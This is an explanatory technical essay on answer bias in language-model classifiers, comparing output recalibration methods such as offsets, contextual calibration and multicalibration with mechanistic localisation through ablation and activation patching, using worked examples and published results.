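# Does a mechanistic explanation of a classifier's bias add anything to recalibrating its outputs?

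## Answer bias and the two ways of treating it

A language model can serve as a classifier by reading a text and a question and picking one of a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" or "negative". Answer bias is the tendency of such a classifier to favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the input's content. Researchers treat it in two ways. In output recalibration, they transform the scores that the model gives to the possible answers and leave its internals unchanged. In mechanistic localisation, they look for the components of the network that cause the bias and test them by intervention. They can then remove or alter those components.

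Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) give a clear example in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both since superseded, to infer the learning styles of 153 undergraduates from their conversations with a problem-solving chatbot. A questionnaire had classified 80 as Active and 73 as Reflective. The models answered as follows.

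| Questionnaire label | Gemini: Active | Gemini: Reflective | GPT-4o: Active | GPT-4o: Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active (80) | 78 | 2 | 23 | 57 |
| Reflective (73) | 70 | 3 | 8 | 65 |

Gemini answered Active for 148 of the 153 students, while GPT-4o, on the same conversations, answered Reflective for 122. Accuracy alone doesn't show these opposite biases. Gemini scored 53% and GPT-4o 58%, and a classifier that always answered Active would score 52%. The bias also depended on the prompt. With 60 solved examples before the input, GPT-4o favored Active instead, classifying 55 of the Active students correctly but only 30 of the Reflective ones.

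Counts like these don't show whether correcting the bias would recover any useful information. A short conversation may contain little evidence of a learning style, in which case removing the bias would leave a classifier that guesses evenly among the answers.

### From prompt to answer

The prompt is the whole text that the model receives, usually an instruction, the input and a cue such as "Sentiment:". A few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples before the input. The model splits all this into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To use the model as a classifier, one chooses a token to stand for each answer and compares only the scores of those tokens, the label logits. The softmax function turns the label logits $z$ into probabilities:

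$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two answers, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Equal logits give 50% each, and a lead of 0.5 gives the leading answer 62%. So anything that raises one label's logit regardless of the input will show up as answer bias.

The usual names for the kinds of answer bias go by what sets them off.

- Common-token bias favours label words that were frequent in the model's training text. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found GPT-3 choosing "book" eleven times as often as "artist" in a task where both topics were equally common.
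- Majority-label bias favours the answer that occurs most often among the solved examples.
- Recency bias favours the answer of the examples nearest the end of the prompt.
- Option-letter bias favours a letter in a multiple-choice question, often A, whichever option stands beside it.
- Option-position bias favours a place in the list, whichever letter marks it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, found both of these in the model Llama-2 7B; since A usually comes first, they add up.
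- Yes/no bias favours one of those two words. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a tendency simply to reply "no", as distinct from a tendency to disagree.
- Surface-cue bias follows a superficial feature of the wording. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), GPT-5.1 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Where the second sentence was the shorter, it answered that it does in 39.4% of cases, against a true share of 33.3%.

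The last kind fits the definition only loosely, because the cue is part of the input even though it has no bearing on the right answer. Scoring tasks have their own form of answer bias, a pull toward the middle of the scale. It affects judges, which are language models that score or compare texts and sometimes pictures. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved it.

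### Two other problems under the same names

In the older, statistical sense of "calibration", a model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A classifier that answered Active for all 153 students at 52.3% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on them, because 52.3% of them are Active, but it would be useless for telling them apart. Zhao and colleagues compare their correction to zeroing a weighing scale and explicitly distinguish it from statistical calibration.

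Reducing answer bias can also improve a model's calibration, but it does not always do so. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) retrained small parts of the model Mistral-7B to weaken its lean toward "No". On one set of yes/no questions, the model then answered "Yes" in 86% of the cases where that was correct, up from 77%, but its calibration error barely changed, from 0.120 to 0.116. On four other sets, the calibration error fell by 0.03 to 0.09.

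Social bias, meaning stereotyped or unfair treatment of groups of people, is different from answer bias, although one table can involve both. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) used a judge to detect social bias in texts that human annotators had already marked. The judge flagged 299 of the 313 texts that the annotators considered biased and 552 of the 1,126 that they did not consider biased. That looks like an answer bias toward "biased", though the counts would be the same if the judge had merely applied a looser standard than the annotators.

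### Correcting the outputs

The simplest form of output recalibration is an offset, a constant added to one answer's logit for every input. With two answers, an offset is equivalent to shifting the decision threshold. For example, if 0.75 is subtracted from the logit of "Positive", the classifier answers Positive only where the model originally gave it more than 68%. One can fit the constant on labelled examples, or estimate it by giving the model an input without content and measuring which answer it favours. In one prompt that Zhao and colleagues tried, GPT-3 rated the string "N/A" 62% Positive. Permutation debiasing instead puts the same question to the model with the options in different orders, either to estimate the bias or to average it out. All of these methods need nothing from the model except its scores. Zhao and colleagues worked through a commercial interface that returned only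 probabilities, whereas localisation requires access to the network itself.

### What goes on inside

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, keeps a running state for each token: a long vector that the literature calls the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the heads in a layer work independently of one another. A feed-forward vector is a fixed direction, stored in a feed-forward layer, that the layer adds with a weight depending on the current state. Write $e$ for the initial vector, $a_j$ for the output of head $j$, $v_i$ for feed-forward vector $i$ and $m_i$ for its weight. The model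 obtains the logit of answer $y$ by multiplying the final state with an output vector $u_y$ that belongs to the answer's token, so the logit is a sum too:

$$z_y = u_y \cdot e + \sum_j u_y \cdot a_j + \sum_i m_i \,(u_y \cdot v_i)$$

(The formula leaves out the rescaling that the model applies to the state just before this step.) Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit.

If some $m_i$ hardly varies between inputs, and $v_i$ points more toward "positive" than toward "negative", that vector adds nearly the same bias every time and acts as an offset inside the network. Zhou and colleagues looked for components of this kind. If all answer bias took this form, and the components acted only on the final logits, deleting them would give almost the same classifier as subtracting a constant from the output logits. Much of the dispute is about how far real biases depart from this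 case.

### Reading a component and intervening on it

The logit lens projects an internal vector onto the vocabulary as if it were the final state, which gives a ranking of words for any layer or single component. A high rank shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in a middle layer, and that information the model does rely on may never rank high.

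The lens can also fail outright. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It can mislead when applied to single components. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes how a head may work by feeding later components, in which case projecting its output directly onto the vocabulary picks up a side effect. An empty reading does not show that a component has no effect either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) concerns vectors that can make a model perform a task even though the lens does not decode them.

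Attention weights, which record how much a head reads from each earlier token, call for similar caution. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the output. A head that always attends to the word "No" may contribute to the bias, but confirming this requires intervening on the head.

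Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it on the inputs tested. The choice of replacement matters more for answer bias than for most behaviours. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. But an average over the task's own inputs preserves whatever the component adds every time, including a constant bias. Zeroing removes the bias along with anything useful the component carried. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because some networks have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

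Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Copying the right state from the first run into the second makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour requires two components, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one stops it.

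*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching yields "definitive causal claims". Heimersheim and Nanda are more cautious. They say a result holds only for the distribution of prompts the experimenter used, and concerns only what differs between the two runs. The second restriction matters for answer bias because patching between a glowing review and a scathing one will not reveal a component that adds the same bias to both. The two prompts have to differ in the suspected cause of the bias, such as the order of the solved examples.

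Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal state as it runs. If the answers shift, the direction can be used to change them, but the experiment does not show whether the model's own bias lies along that direction.

### Why the mechanism might or might not matter

One can argue that only a classifier's outputs matter, because people act on its answers and never see its internal state. The best early evidence for this comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the combined effect of common-token, majority-label and recency bias was typically a simple shift in the output distribution. In one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave too many false positives at the usual threshold of 50%, but at a threshold of 68% it was right 94% of the time. This is a single prompt on a 2020 model, with the threshold chosen in hindsight, but it does show that a badly placed threshold can hide a capable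 classifier.

Zhou and colleagues object that such corrections start from external observations and leave the internal causes poorly understood. The objection has some force, because the bias that Zhao and colleagues measured changed with the examples, their order and the format of the prompt, so each new prompt needs a new estimate. A deleted component, by contrast, stays deleted for every prompt. But the strength of the objection depends on whether that component also causes the bias under new prompts, which has to be tested.

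The two approaches may also serve different purposes. An offset determines which answer to return, given the scores. A correct account of the mechanism explains why the scores favor one answer, and might therefore make it possible to predict which untested inputs will show the same bias. Someone who needs labels for one fixed task could do without the explanation, but may need it if the prompt or task is about to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems. Answer bias is a small enough case on which to test that question. Knowing the mechanism is worth the effort if it leads to a more accurate classifier than a fitted offset does, to corrections that transfer better to other prompts or tasks without refitting, or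 to warnings of errors that recalibration would have missed.

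## What an output correction can and cannot change

Suppose a classifier answers yes or no, and define its score for an input $x$ as the label logit of "yes" minus the label logit of "no". The classifier answers yes when the score is above zero. One can think of the score as a sum of three parts:

$$s(x) = e(x) + c + b(x)$$

The evidence $e(x)$ is the part that bears on the right answer. The constant $c$ is the bias shared by all inputs. The term $b(x)$ is bias that varies with the input, for instance because long texts push the model toward "yes". We define $b(x)$ to average zero over the inputs in question, which makes the split unique and makes $c$ the average bias. The value of $c$ can therefore change with the mix of inputs, even if the network stays the same.

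Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, derive a similar split from Bayes' rule. Write $P^*$ for the true probabilities, $P_M$ for the model's probabilities given its prompt, and 1 and 0 for yes and no. The correct log-odds are then

$$L^*(x) = s(x) + \log\frac{P^*(x \mid 1)\,P_M(x \mid 0)}{P^*(x \mid 0)\,P_M(x \mid 1)} + \log\frac{P^*(1)\,P_M(0)}{P^*(0)\,P_M(1)}$$

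The last term corrects the model's expectation of how common each answer is. It is the same for every input, so an offset can supply it. The middle term depends on the input and includes evidence that the model missed as well as bias. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's biases typically amounted to a simple shift, which in effect means that the last term dominated.

### Why an offset leaves the ranking alone

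Subtract a constant $k$ from every score. For any two inputs, the difference between their scores stays the same, so whichever ranked higher before still does. The ROC curve depends only on this ranking. It plots, for every possible threshold, the share of true yes-inputs that the classifier accepts against the share of true no-inputs that it wrongly accepts. A threshold of $t$ on the new scores accepts exactly the inputs that a threshold of $t + k$ accepted on the old ones, so the curve consists of the same points. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen yes-input $X_1$ scores higher than a randomly chosen no-input $X_0$, with ties counting half, and it doesn't change either:

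$$P\big(s(X_1) - k > s(X_0) - k\big) = P\big(s(X_1) > s(X_0)\big)$$

*proxymate* (2026) gives the same proof for any strictly increasing function of the score. The proof covers Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one fitted constant and adds another, as long as the multiplier is positive. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that it can change the ranking only by creating ties.

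Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) point out in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that any yes/no rule made by thresholding the recalibrated score could also be made by thresholding the original score. A recalibrated classifier can therefore never beat the original with its best threshold. Any gain in accuracy comes from moving a badly placed threshold, as in the sentiment prompt that Zhao and colleagues tried.

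Results from recent models are consistent with the proof. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the predictions of several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The AUC changed by 0.003 for one model and by less than 0.001 for the others. A single increasing map would have left the AUC unchanged, so the small differences may come from fitting a separate map for each domain.

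Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also show which errors are left over. Let $Y$ be 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the classifier's probability of yes. Let $C$ be the actual frequency of yes among all inputs that receive that probability, and $Q$ the true probability of yes given everything in the input. The expected squared error, or Brier score, splits into

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2] + E[Q(1-Q)]$$

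Recalibration can remove the first term. The last term is uncertainty that no classifier using the same input could remove. The middle term is the grouping loss, which arises when inputs with different true probabilities share a score. In an example from *Beyond calibration* (2022), half the inputs have a 90% chance of being yes and the other half have a 10% chance, but the classifier gives 50% to all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its grouping loss is 0.16. The paper proves that perfect recalibration does not change this loss.

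### A worked example

Four inputs are enough to show what input-dependent bias does. The evidence is +1 when the right answer is yes and -1 when it is no. The bias adds 3 toward "yes" for long inputs and nothing for short ones.

| Input | Right answer | Evidence | Length bias | Score | Score minus 1.5 | Score minus its group's offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | yes | +1 | +3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
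| Long | no | -1 | +3 | 2 | 0.5 | -1 |
| Short | yes | +1 | 0 | 1 | -0.5 | 1 |
| Short | no | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2.5 | -1 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0 | | | | 75% | 50% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0, the classifier gets three of the four inputs right and wrongly answers yes to the long input whose correct answer is no. Moving the threshold to 3 fixes that error but turns the short yes-input into a no, so accuracy is still 75%. Any threshold that divides the inputs differently gives 50%. No threshold gets all four right because the long no-input scores 2 and the short yes-input scores 1. The other three pairs of a yes-input and a no-input are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

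A user without labels might subtract the mean score, which is 1.5. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction of this kind. Here the evidence averages zero, so the subtraction removes $c$ exactly, but accuracy falls to 50%. The remaining bias, $b(x)$, is +1.5 for long inputs and -1.5 for short ones, which cancel in the mean, so the classifier now answers yes to every long input and no to every short one. Its answers go from three to one to two of each, and anyone who judged the correction by those counts would think it had worked.

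Using one offset per length group makes every answer right, because subtracting 3 from the outputs for long inputs and 0 from those for short ones leaves only the evidence.

A black-box user who suspects length can find this correction too. The long inputs have an average score of 3 and the short ones an average of 0. That alone doesn't prove bias, because the correct answer might be yes more often for long texts. A few labelled examples would show whether it is. The user could also test for bias by adding irrelevant filler to the short inputs. Their scores would rise from 1 to 4 and from -1 to 2, and since filler carries no evidence, the rise is bias. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) describes a related experiment on models that read images as well as text. It fits a scale and an offset to the distortion that irrelevant text causes, then inverts them. On held-out questions from four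 benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 3.2 to 7.9 points over the uncorrected answers.

The example favors output methods in one respect, because all four scores are different. A non-monotonic function of the score could therefore classify all four inputs correctly, answering yes at 4, no at 2, yes at 1 and no at -1. If the length bias were 2 instead of 3, the long no-input and the short yes-input would both score 1, and the grouping loss would be 0.125. Separating those two inputs would then require knowing their length as well as their score.

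### Several answers and per-class scaling

With more than two answers, an offset is a list of constants, one for each label logit. Only the differences between the constants matter, so an offset for $K$ answers has $K - 1$ free parameters. The offset does not change how inputs rank by the difference between any two label logits.

An offset to the logits can, however, change how inputs rank by the probability of a single answer. Suppose a classifier gives answers 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each on one input, and answers 1 and 3 a probability of 50% each on another. Lowering the logit of answer 3 by 2 leaves answer 1 at 50% on the first input but raises it to 88% on the second. An AUC that compares one answer with all the rest can therefore change under a plain offset, so a gain in that AUC is not enough to show that a method did something deeper.

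Scaling goes a step further. Temperature scaling, which Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, describes as a one-parameter extension of Platt scaling, divides all logits by the same positive number. It makes the model more or less confident but never changes which answer comes out on top. Gundem and colleagues instead fit a separate scale and offset for each answer:

$$L_c(x) = w_c\, m_c(x) + b_c$$

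Here $m_c(x)$ is the model's log-odds of answer $c$ against a reference answer, and $b_c$ is a constant, unlike the $b(x)$ above. If the scales differ between answers, the boundary between them tilts as well as shifts. A negative scale reverses it. In their two-answer illustration, the best offset raises a classifier's accuracy from 30% to 50%, while changing the sign of its scores raises it to 80%. They found a similar effect with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an older model, on a five-grade sentiment test. With eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 25% under earlier corrections to 44% under theirs, which they attribute to a negative scale.

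Scaling the score can remove input-dependent bias only to the extent that the bias varies with the score. In the worked example, the bias varies with length, and no combination of one scale and one offset classifies more than 75% of inputs correctly.

### Correcting many groups at once

Offsets for long and short inputs are a small case of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced as a fairness standard in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each group. The groups may overlap, so one text can count as long, informal and about medicine at once.

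The basic procedure starts with the existing predictions and some labelled examples. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, lay out its steps. It looks for the combination of a group $g$ and a predicted value $v$ that has the largest

$$P(\text{group } g,\ \text{prediction } v) \times (v - u)^2$$

where $u$ is the actual frequency of yes in that combination. It replaces $v$ with $u$ there and then searches again. Each replacement lowers the expected squared error by exactly this product, so the finished predictor has no greater squared error than the one it started from, apart from sampling error in the estimates.

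A correction that depends on the group as well as the score can reorder inputs. *Heterogeneous Calibration* (2022) uses this reordering and derives the transformation to apply within each part of the data to maximise the AUC.

The user doesn't have to name the groups, either. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues supply a set of features, and decision trees search for regions where the predictions are off. At Meta, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live use, all of them decision-tree models, not language models. Group-wise correction can also improve a model's ranking, but often only slightly. In a separate comparison of 120 models, the AUC rose for 80% of them, and the median gain was 0.17%.

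These methods need labels, and they can correct only for features that someone has recorded or that a program can extract from the text. If a stray formatting mark triggers the bias and no feature captures that mark, the search will miss it. An explanation of the mechanism might reveal the mark, but once the mark is known, one can add it as a group and correct the outputs. This makes it harder to say what the explanation itself contributed.

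### Four tests of whether a mechanism adds something

Each way in which a mechanism might help needs its own test, with its own control.

1. **A better fix from the same data.** The control is an output correction fitted on the same examples, including any that the researchers used to find the mechanism. If they know that length matters, the control gets an offset for each length group. A second control applies an equally large intervention to randomly chosen components.
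2. **Transfer without refitting.** The control is an offset fitted on the old prompt and carried over unchanged to the new prompt or task. An offset refitted there shows how much improvement was available.
3. **Prediction of failures in advance.** From the mechanism, the researchers should be able to list inputs that the recalibrated classifier will get wrong, before they see any labels for them. The control is a list by someone who has seen only the outputs, or one from a program that searches for miscalibrated groups.
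4. **A correct choice between kinds of fix.** The mechanism should show whether the classifier needs one offset, several, a change of scale or retraining. The control is to try them all and keep whichever does best on held-out labelled examples.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, give an example of a fair comparison for the better fix, although they study confidence rather than answer bias. They found directions in the model's internal state that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones. They steered the model along these directions and, separately, fine-tuned it with a penalty on changes outside them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it with no penalty and with a penalty based on random directions. The calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B on a set of open-ended questions was as follows:

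| Treatment | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.543 |
| Steering | 0.458 |
| Fine-tuning with random directions | 0.136 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

The ambiguity directions give a gain of 0.453 over the untreated model and 0.037 over ordinary fine-tuning. Nikas and colleagues then applied the same four output calibrators to the base, steered and fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. They report that fine-tuning could often improve on output calibration alone, but they make no such general claim for steering.

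A test of whether an ablation transfers to new tasks also needs an output correction as a control, because output corrections sometimes transfer too. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, a scale and an offset fitted on one dataset improved LLaVA's accuracy on every other dataset tried, without refitting. An ablation's transfer to a new task is therefore not enough to show that intervening on the mechanism was necessary.

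Predicting failures is the hardest of the tests to pass by accident. In the worked example, someone who found a component that responds to length could predict that long inputs whose correct label is "no" would still be classified as "yes" after subtracting the mean. But a user who routinely compares errors across length groups would predict the same thing, so knowing the mechanism adds something only if it helps identify inputs that those checks would miss.

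*proxymate* gives a rule for choosing a fix without access to the network. If the AUC is low, it recommends new features, retraining or a different model, because no increasing transformation of the outputs will correct their ranking. A mechanistic explanation could still help when there are too few labelled examples to measure the AUC or compare the candidate fixes reliably.

### What each approach needs

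The approaches also differ in what they demand of the user.

| Approach | Scores | Data | Extra model runs | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from a content-free input | Label probabilities | None | 1 per prompt | No |
| Offset from a batch average | Label probabilities | Unlabelled inputs | None | No |
| Permutation debiasing | Label probabilities, or answers to count | Unlabelled inputs | 1 for each further order of the options | No |
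| Fitted offset or scale | Label probabilities | Labelled examples | 1 per labelled example | No |
| Multicalibration | Any graded confidence | Labelled examples with groups or features | 1 per labelled example | No |
| Mechanistic localisation | Label logits and internal states | Prompts that differ in the suspected cause | Many during the search, none afterwards | Yes |

These are minimum requirements. One variant of the content-free method averages over random text from the same domain, and the version that Zhou, Wan and colleagues compared takes 20 extra runs of the model. Gundem and colleagues avoid outside data by using some of the solved examples as the prompt and the others as labelled test cases, but they have to run the model on many such splits.

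Most of the compute for localisation goes into the search. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so ablating them one at a time takes 1,024 runs for each test prompt. Once the researchers have found the component, removing it adds no compute to later answers. Permutation debiasing needs no search, but it multiplies the compute for every answer when it averages over orders.

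### Models that reason first or hide their probabilities

All of this assumes that the model answers straight after the prompt. A model that reasons at length writes a text $r$ first and then answers in light of it, so its overall probability of yes is an average over the texts it might have written:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{yes} \mid x, r)$$

By the end of its reasoning, the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. Suppose 70% of the reasoning texts lead to a near-certain yes and 30% to a near-certain no. A moderate offset on the final label logits then changes almost nothing, and an offset large enough to change the answers would flip nearly all the yeses or nearly all the noes. To apply a useful offset, one has to run the model several times, estimate the 70% and correct that figure. The bias is also harder to localise, because it may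 have entered at any earlier step of the reasoning.

If the reasoning is visible, it can help with the correction. Fedorova and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B with a separate predictor of whether its answers were correct, which they had already multicalibrated by topic. On computer-security questions where the predictor gave 70% to 80% confidence, it seemed accurate, since its confidence averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, against 90.6% for the rest, so overconfidence in the first group had offset underconfidence in the second. Grouping by such traits of the reasoning as well as by topic lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with grouping by topic alone. The method needs labelled outcomes and another model to annotate the reasoning. The reasoning's visible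 traits must correlate with the errors, but the reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of the computation.

When a provider hides the probabilities, the user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge using one such number per comparison. But Nikas and colleagues found stated confidence consistently less well calibrated than confidence taken from the logits. The user can instead run the model repeatedly and count its answers. In the worked example, the two long inputs have scores of 4 and 2, which correspond to 98% and 88% yes, and telling these apart reliably takes several dozen runs for each input. With a single bare answer per input, both come out as yes, and even a user who knows that length causes the bias cannot tell them apart.

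## Label bias in few-shot prompts, corrected from the outputs

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 a few-shot prompt with two labelled film reviews, a negative one followed by a positive one. The model classified 88.5% of new review sentences correctly. When they swapped the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about what guessing would give. They also tried every order of the examples within each of ten sets of four, and order alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The variation persisted with sixteen examples and, on some tasks, with the largest version of the model.

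"Calibrate Before Use" traced the variation in few-shot accuracy to majority-label, recency and common-token bias, using only the model's output probabilities. The corrections proposed in that paper and in later work also use only the outputs, so they are the natural controls for a later method that deletes the model components behind the same biases.

### The evidence for the three biases

To measure majority-label bias, Zhao and colleagues varied the labels in a four-example prompt and counted how often the model answered Positive on a balanced test set. The model mostly answered Positive when most of the examples were Positive. They found the same bias in a fact-completion task with items such as "Obama was born in". The model repeated one of the four answers in its prompt 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

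This bias can make one solved example worse than none. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia texts on 14 topics, the small model's accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's topic.

Recency bias appeared even in balanced prompts. When two Positive examples were followed by two Negative ones, the model was heavily biased toward Negative. After three Positive examples and one Negative, it predicted Negative nearly 90% of the time, so the last example outweighed the majority. In the fact-completion task, the model overused the answers of the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16.

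The evidence for common-token bias is weaker because it is only correlational. Across the 14 DBPedia topics, the frequency of a topic's name in a large text collection correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose that topic. GPT-3 may favour topics with common names for other reasons.

### Dividing by the answer to "N/A"

Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, has three steps.

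1. Keep the prompt as it is, but put a content-free string such as "N/A" where the input would go.
2. Record the probability $p_y(\varnothing)$ that the model gives to each answer $y$, rescaled so that the answers sum to one.
3. For each real input $x$, divide the model's probabilities by these values and choose the answer with the largest ratio:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(\varnothing)}$$

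In practice they averaged the probabilities from three strings: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. Dividing a probability by a constant subtracts a constant from its logarithm, so this correction is an offset. With two answers, the content-free probability becomes the new threshold. In the prompt where GPT-3 rated "N/A" 62% Positive, the corrected classifier answers Positive only when GPT-3 gives Positive a probability above 62%.

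The method assumes that the string carries no evidence for any answer and that the model is as biased on real inputs as it is on the string. It also treats all answers as equally common, since it adjusts the outputs to make every answer equally probable on the string.

A made-up example with three answers shows the arithmetic. The model strongly favours "positive". Given the input "N/A", it assigns 0.60 to positive, 0.30 to neutral and 0.10 to negative. Each cell below lists the values for the three answers in that order.

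| Review | Right answer | Model's probabilities | Divided by those for "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | **1.3** / 0.5 / 0.5 |
| B | neutral | 0.60 / 0.35 / 0.05 | 1.0 / **1.2** / 0.5 |
| C | negative | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.8 / 0.7 / **3.0** |

The uncorrected model classifies all three reviews as positive, and after the division all three answers are right. But suppose the model processes "N/A" like a mildly neutral review and gives it 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The ratios for review B become 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so the classifier labels it positive again.

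The correction often raised accuracy substantially on real tasks. Without solved examples, the largest GPT-3 went from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. With one example, the small version's DBPedia accuracy rose from 25.9% to 61.6%, which more than reversed the loss from adding that example. Accuracy barely changed when the model had little bias left. On film reviews with eight examples, the largest version scored 95.6% before the correction and 95.3% after.

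Zhao and colleagues also compared their estimate with the best possible set of divisors, which they found using labelled data. On news topics, contextual calibration performed nearly as well as those divisors, so a better estimate of the same kind of bias could have added little for that task.

In their own results, calibration sometimes lowered accuracy. On CB, a set of passages where the model must say whether a statement is true, false or neither, GPT-2's accuracy without examples fell from 44.6% to 17.9%. The choice of calibration string also mattered. In one comparison on film reviews, calibrating with "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while calibrating with "the man." raised it to 79.4%, although neither string expresses an opinion of a film.

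### Random words from the task's own texts

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) identifies a bias that an input of "N/A" cannot reveal. Suppose a model classifies patients as sick or healthy from their medical notes. Most medical writing concerns sick people, so the ordinary vocabulary of the notes may push the model toward "sick" even when the patient is well.

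A test of this idea used tweets that human annotators had marked as hateful or neutral, in nearly equal numbers. GPT-J gave the two answers roughly equal probability when the input was random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words were drawn at random from the tweets. The bias is nearly constant across the task's inputs, so an offset can remove it, but only if the offset is estimated from input that contains the task's vocabulary.

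Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and measure it as

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left| P(y \mid \text{random English words}) - P(y \mid \text{random task words}) \right|$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.45 for the hate-speech set. Their correction, domain-context calibration, works as follows.

1. Pool the words of the task's unlabelled texts.
2. Draw words at random until the string is as long as the average text, and record the model's answer probabilities for it.
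3. Repeat this 20 times and average the results.
4. Divide by these averages, as in contextual calibration.

The method relies on the jumble of random words having no meaning as a whole and containing words from every class, so that the evidence for the different classes roughly cancels. If nearly all the texts in a task belong to one class, the random words will carry evidence for that class, and the correction will remove some of that evidence along with the bias.

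Across 24 datasets, the correction raised GPT-J's macro-F1 by 20% on average. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each answer and weights all answers equally, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores badly.) GPT-3 gained 18% on a subset of them. The difference from contextual calibration was greatest on tasks with strong domain-label bias. These are the average scores on three such tasks, which ask whether a tweet is hateful, ironic or offensive:

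| Model and prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 examples | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, 8 examples | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, with instructions | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

The last model is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. That training raised the uncorrected score, but contextual calibration still lowered it.

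Part of the harm comes from the calibration string itself. On sentiment tasks, calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" left it biased toward "positive", and a longer run of "N/A" made the bias worse, while an equally long run of random English words did not. Long inputs also did better with long calibration strings, and short inputs with short ones. So the bias depends partly on input length, and an offset estimated at the average length is a compromise.

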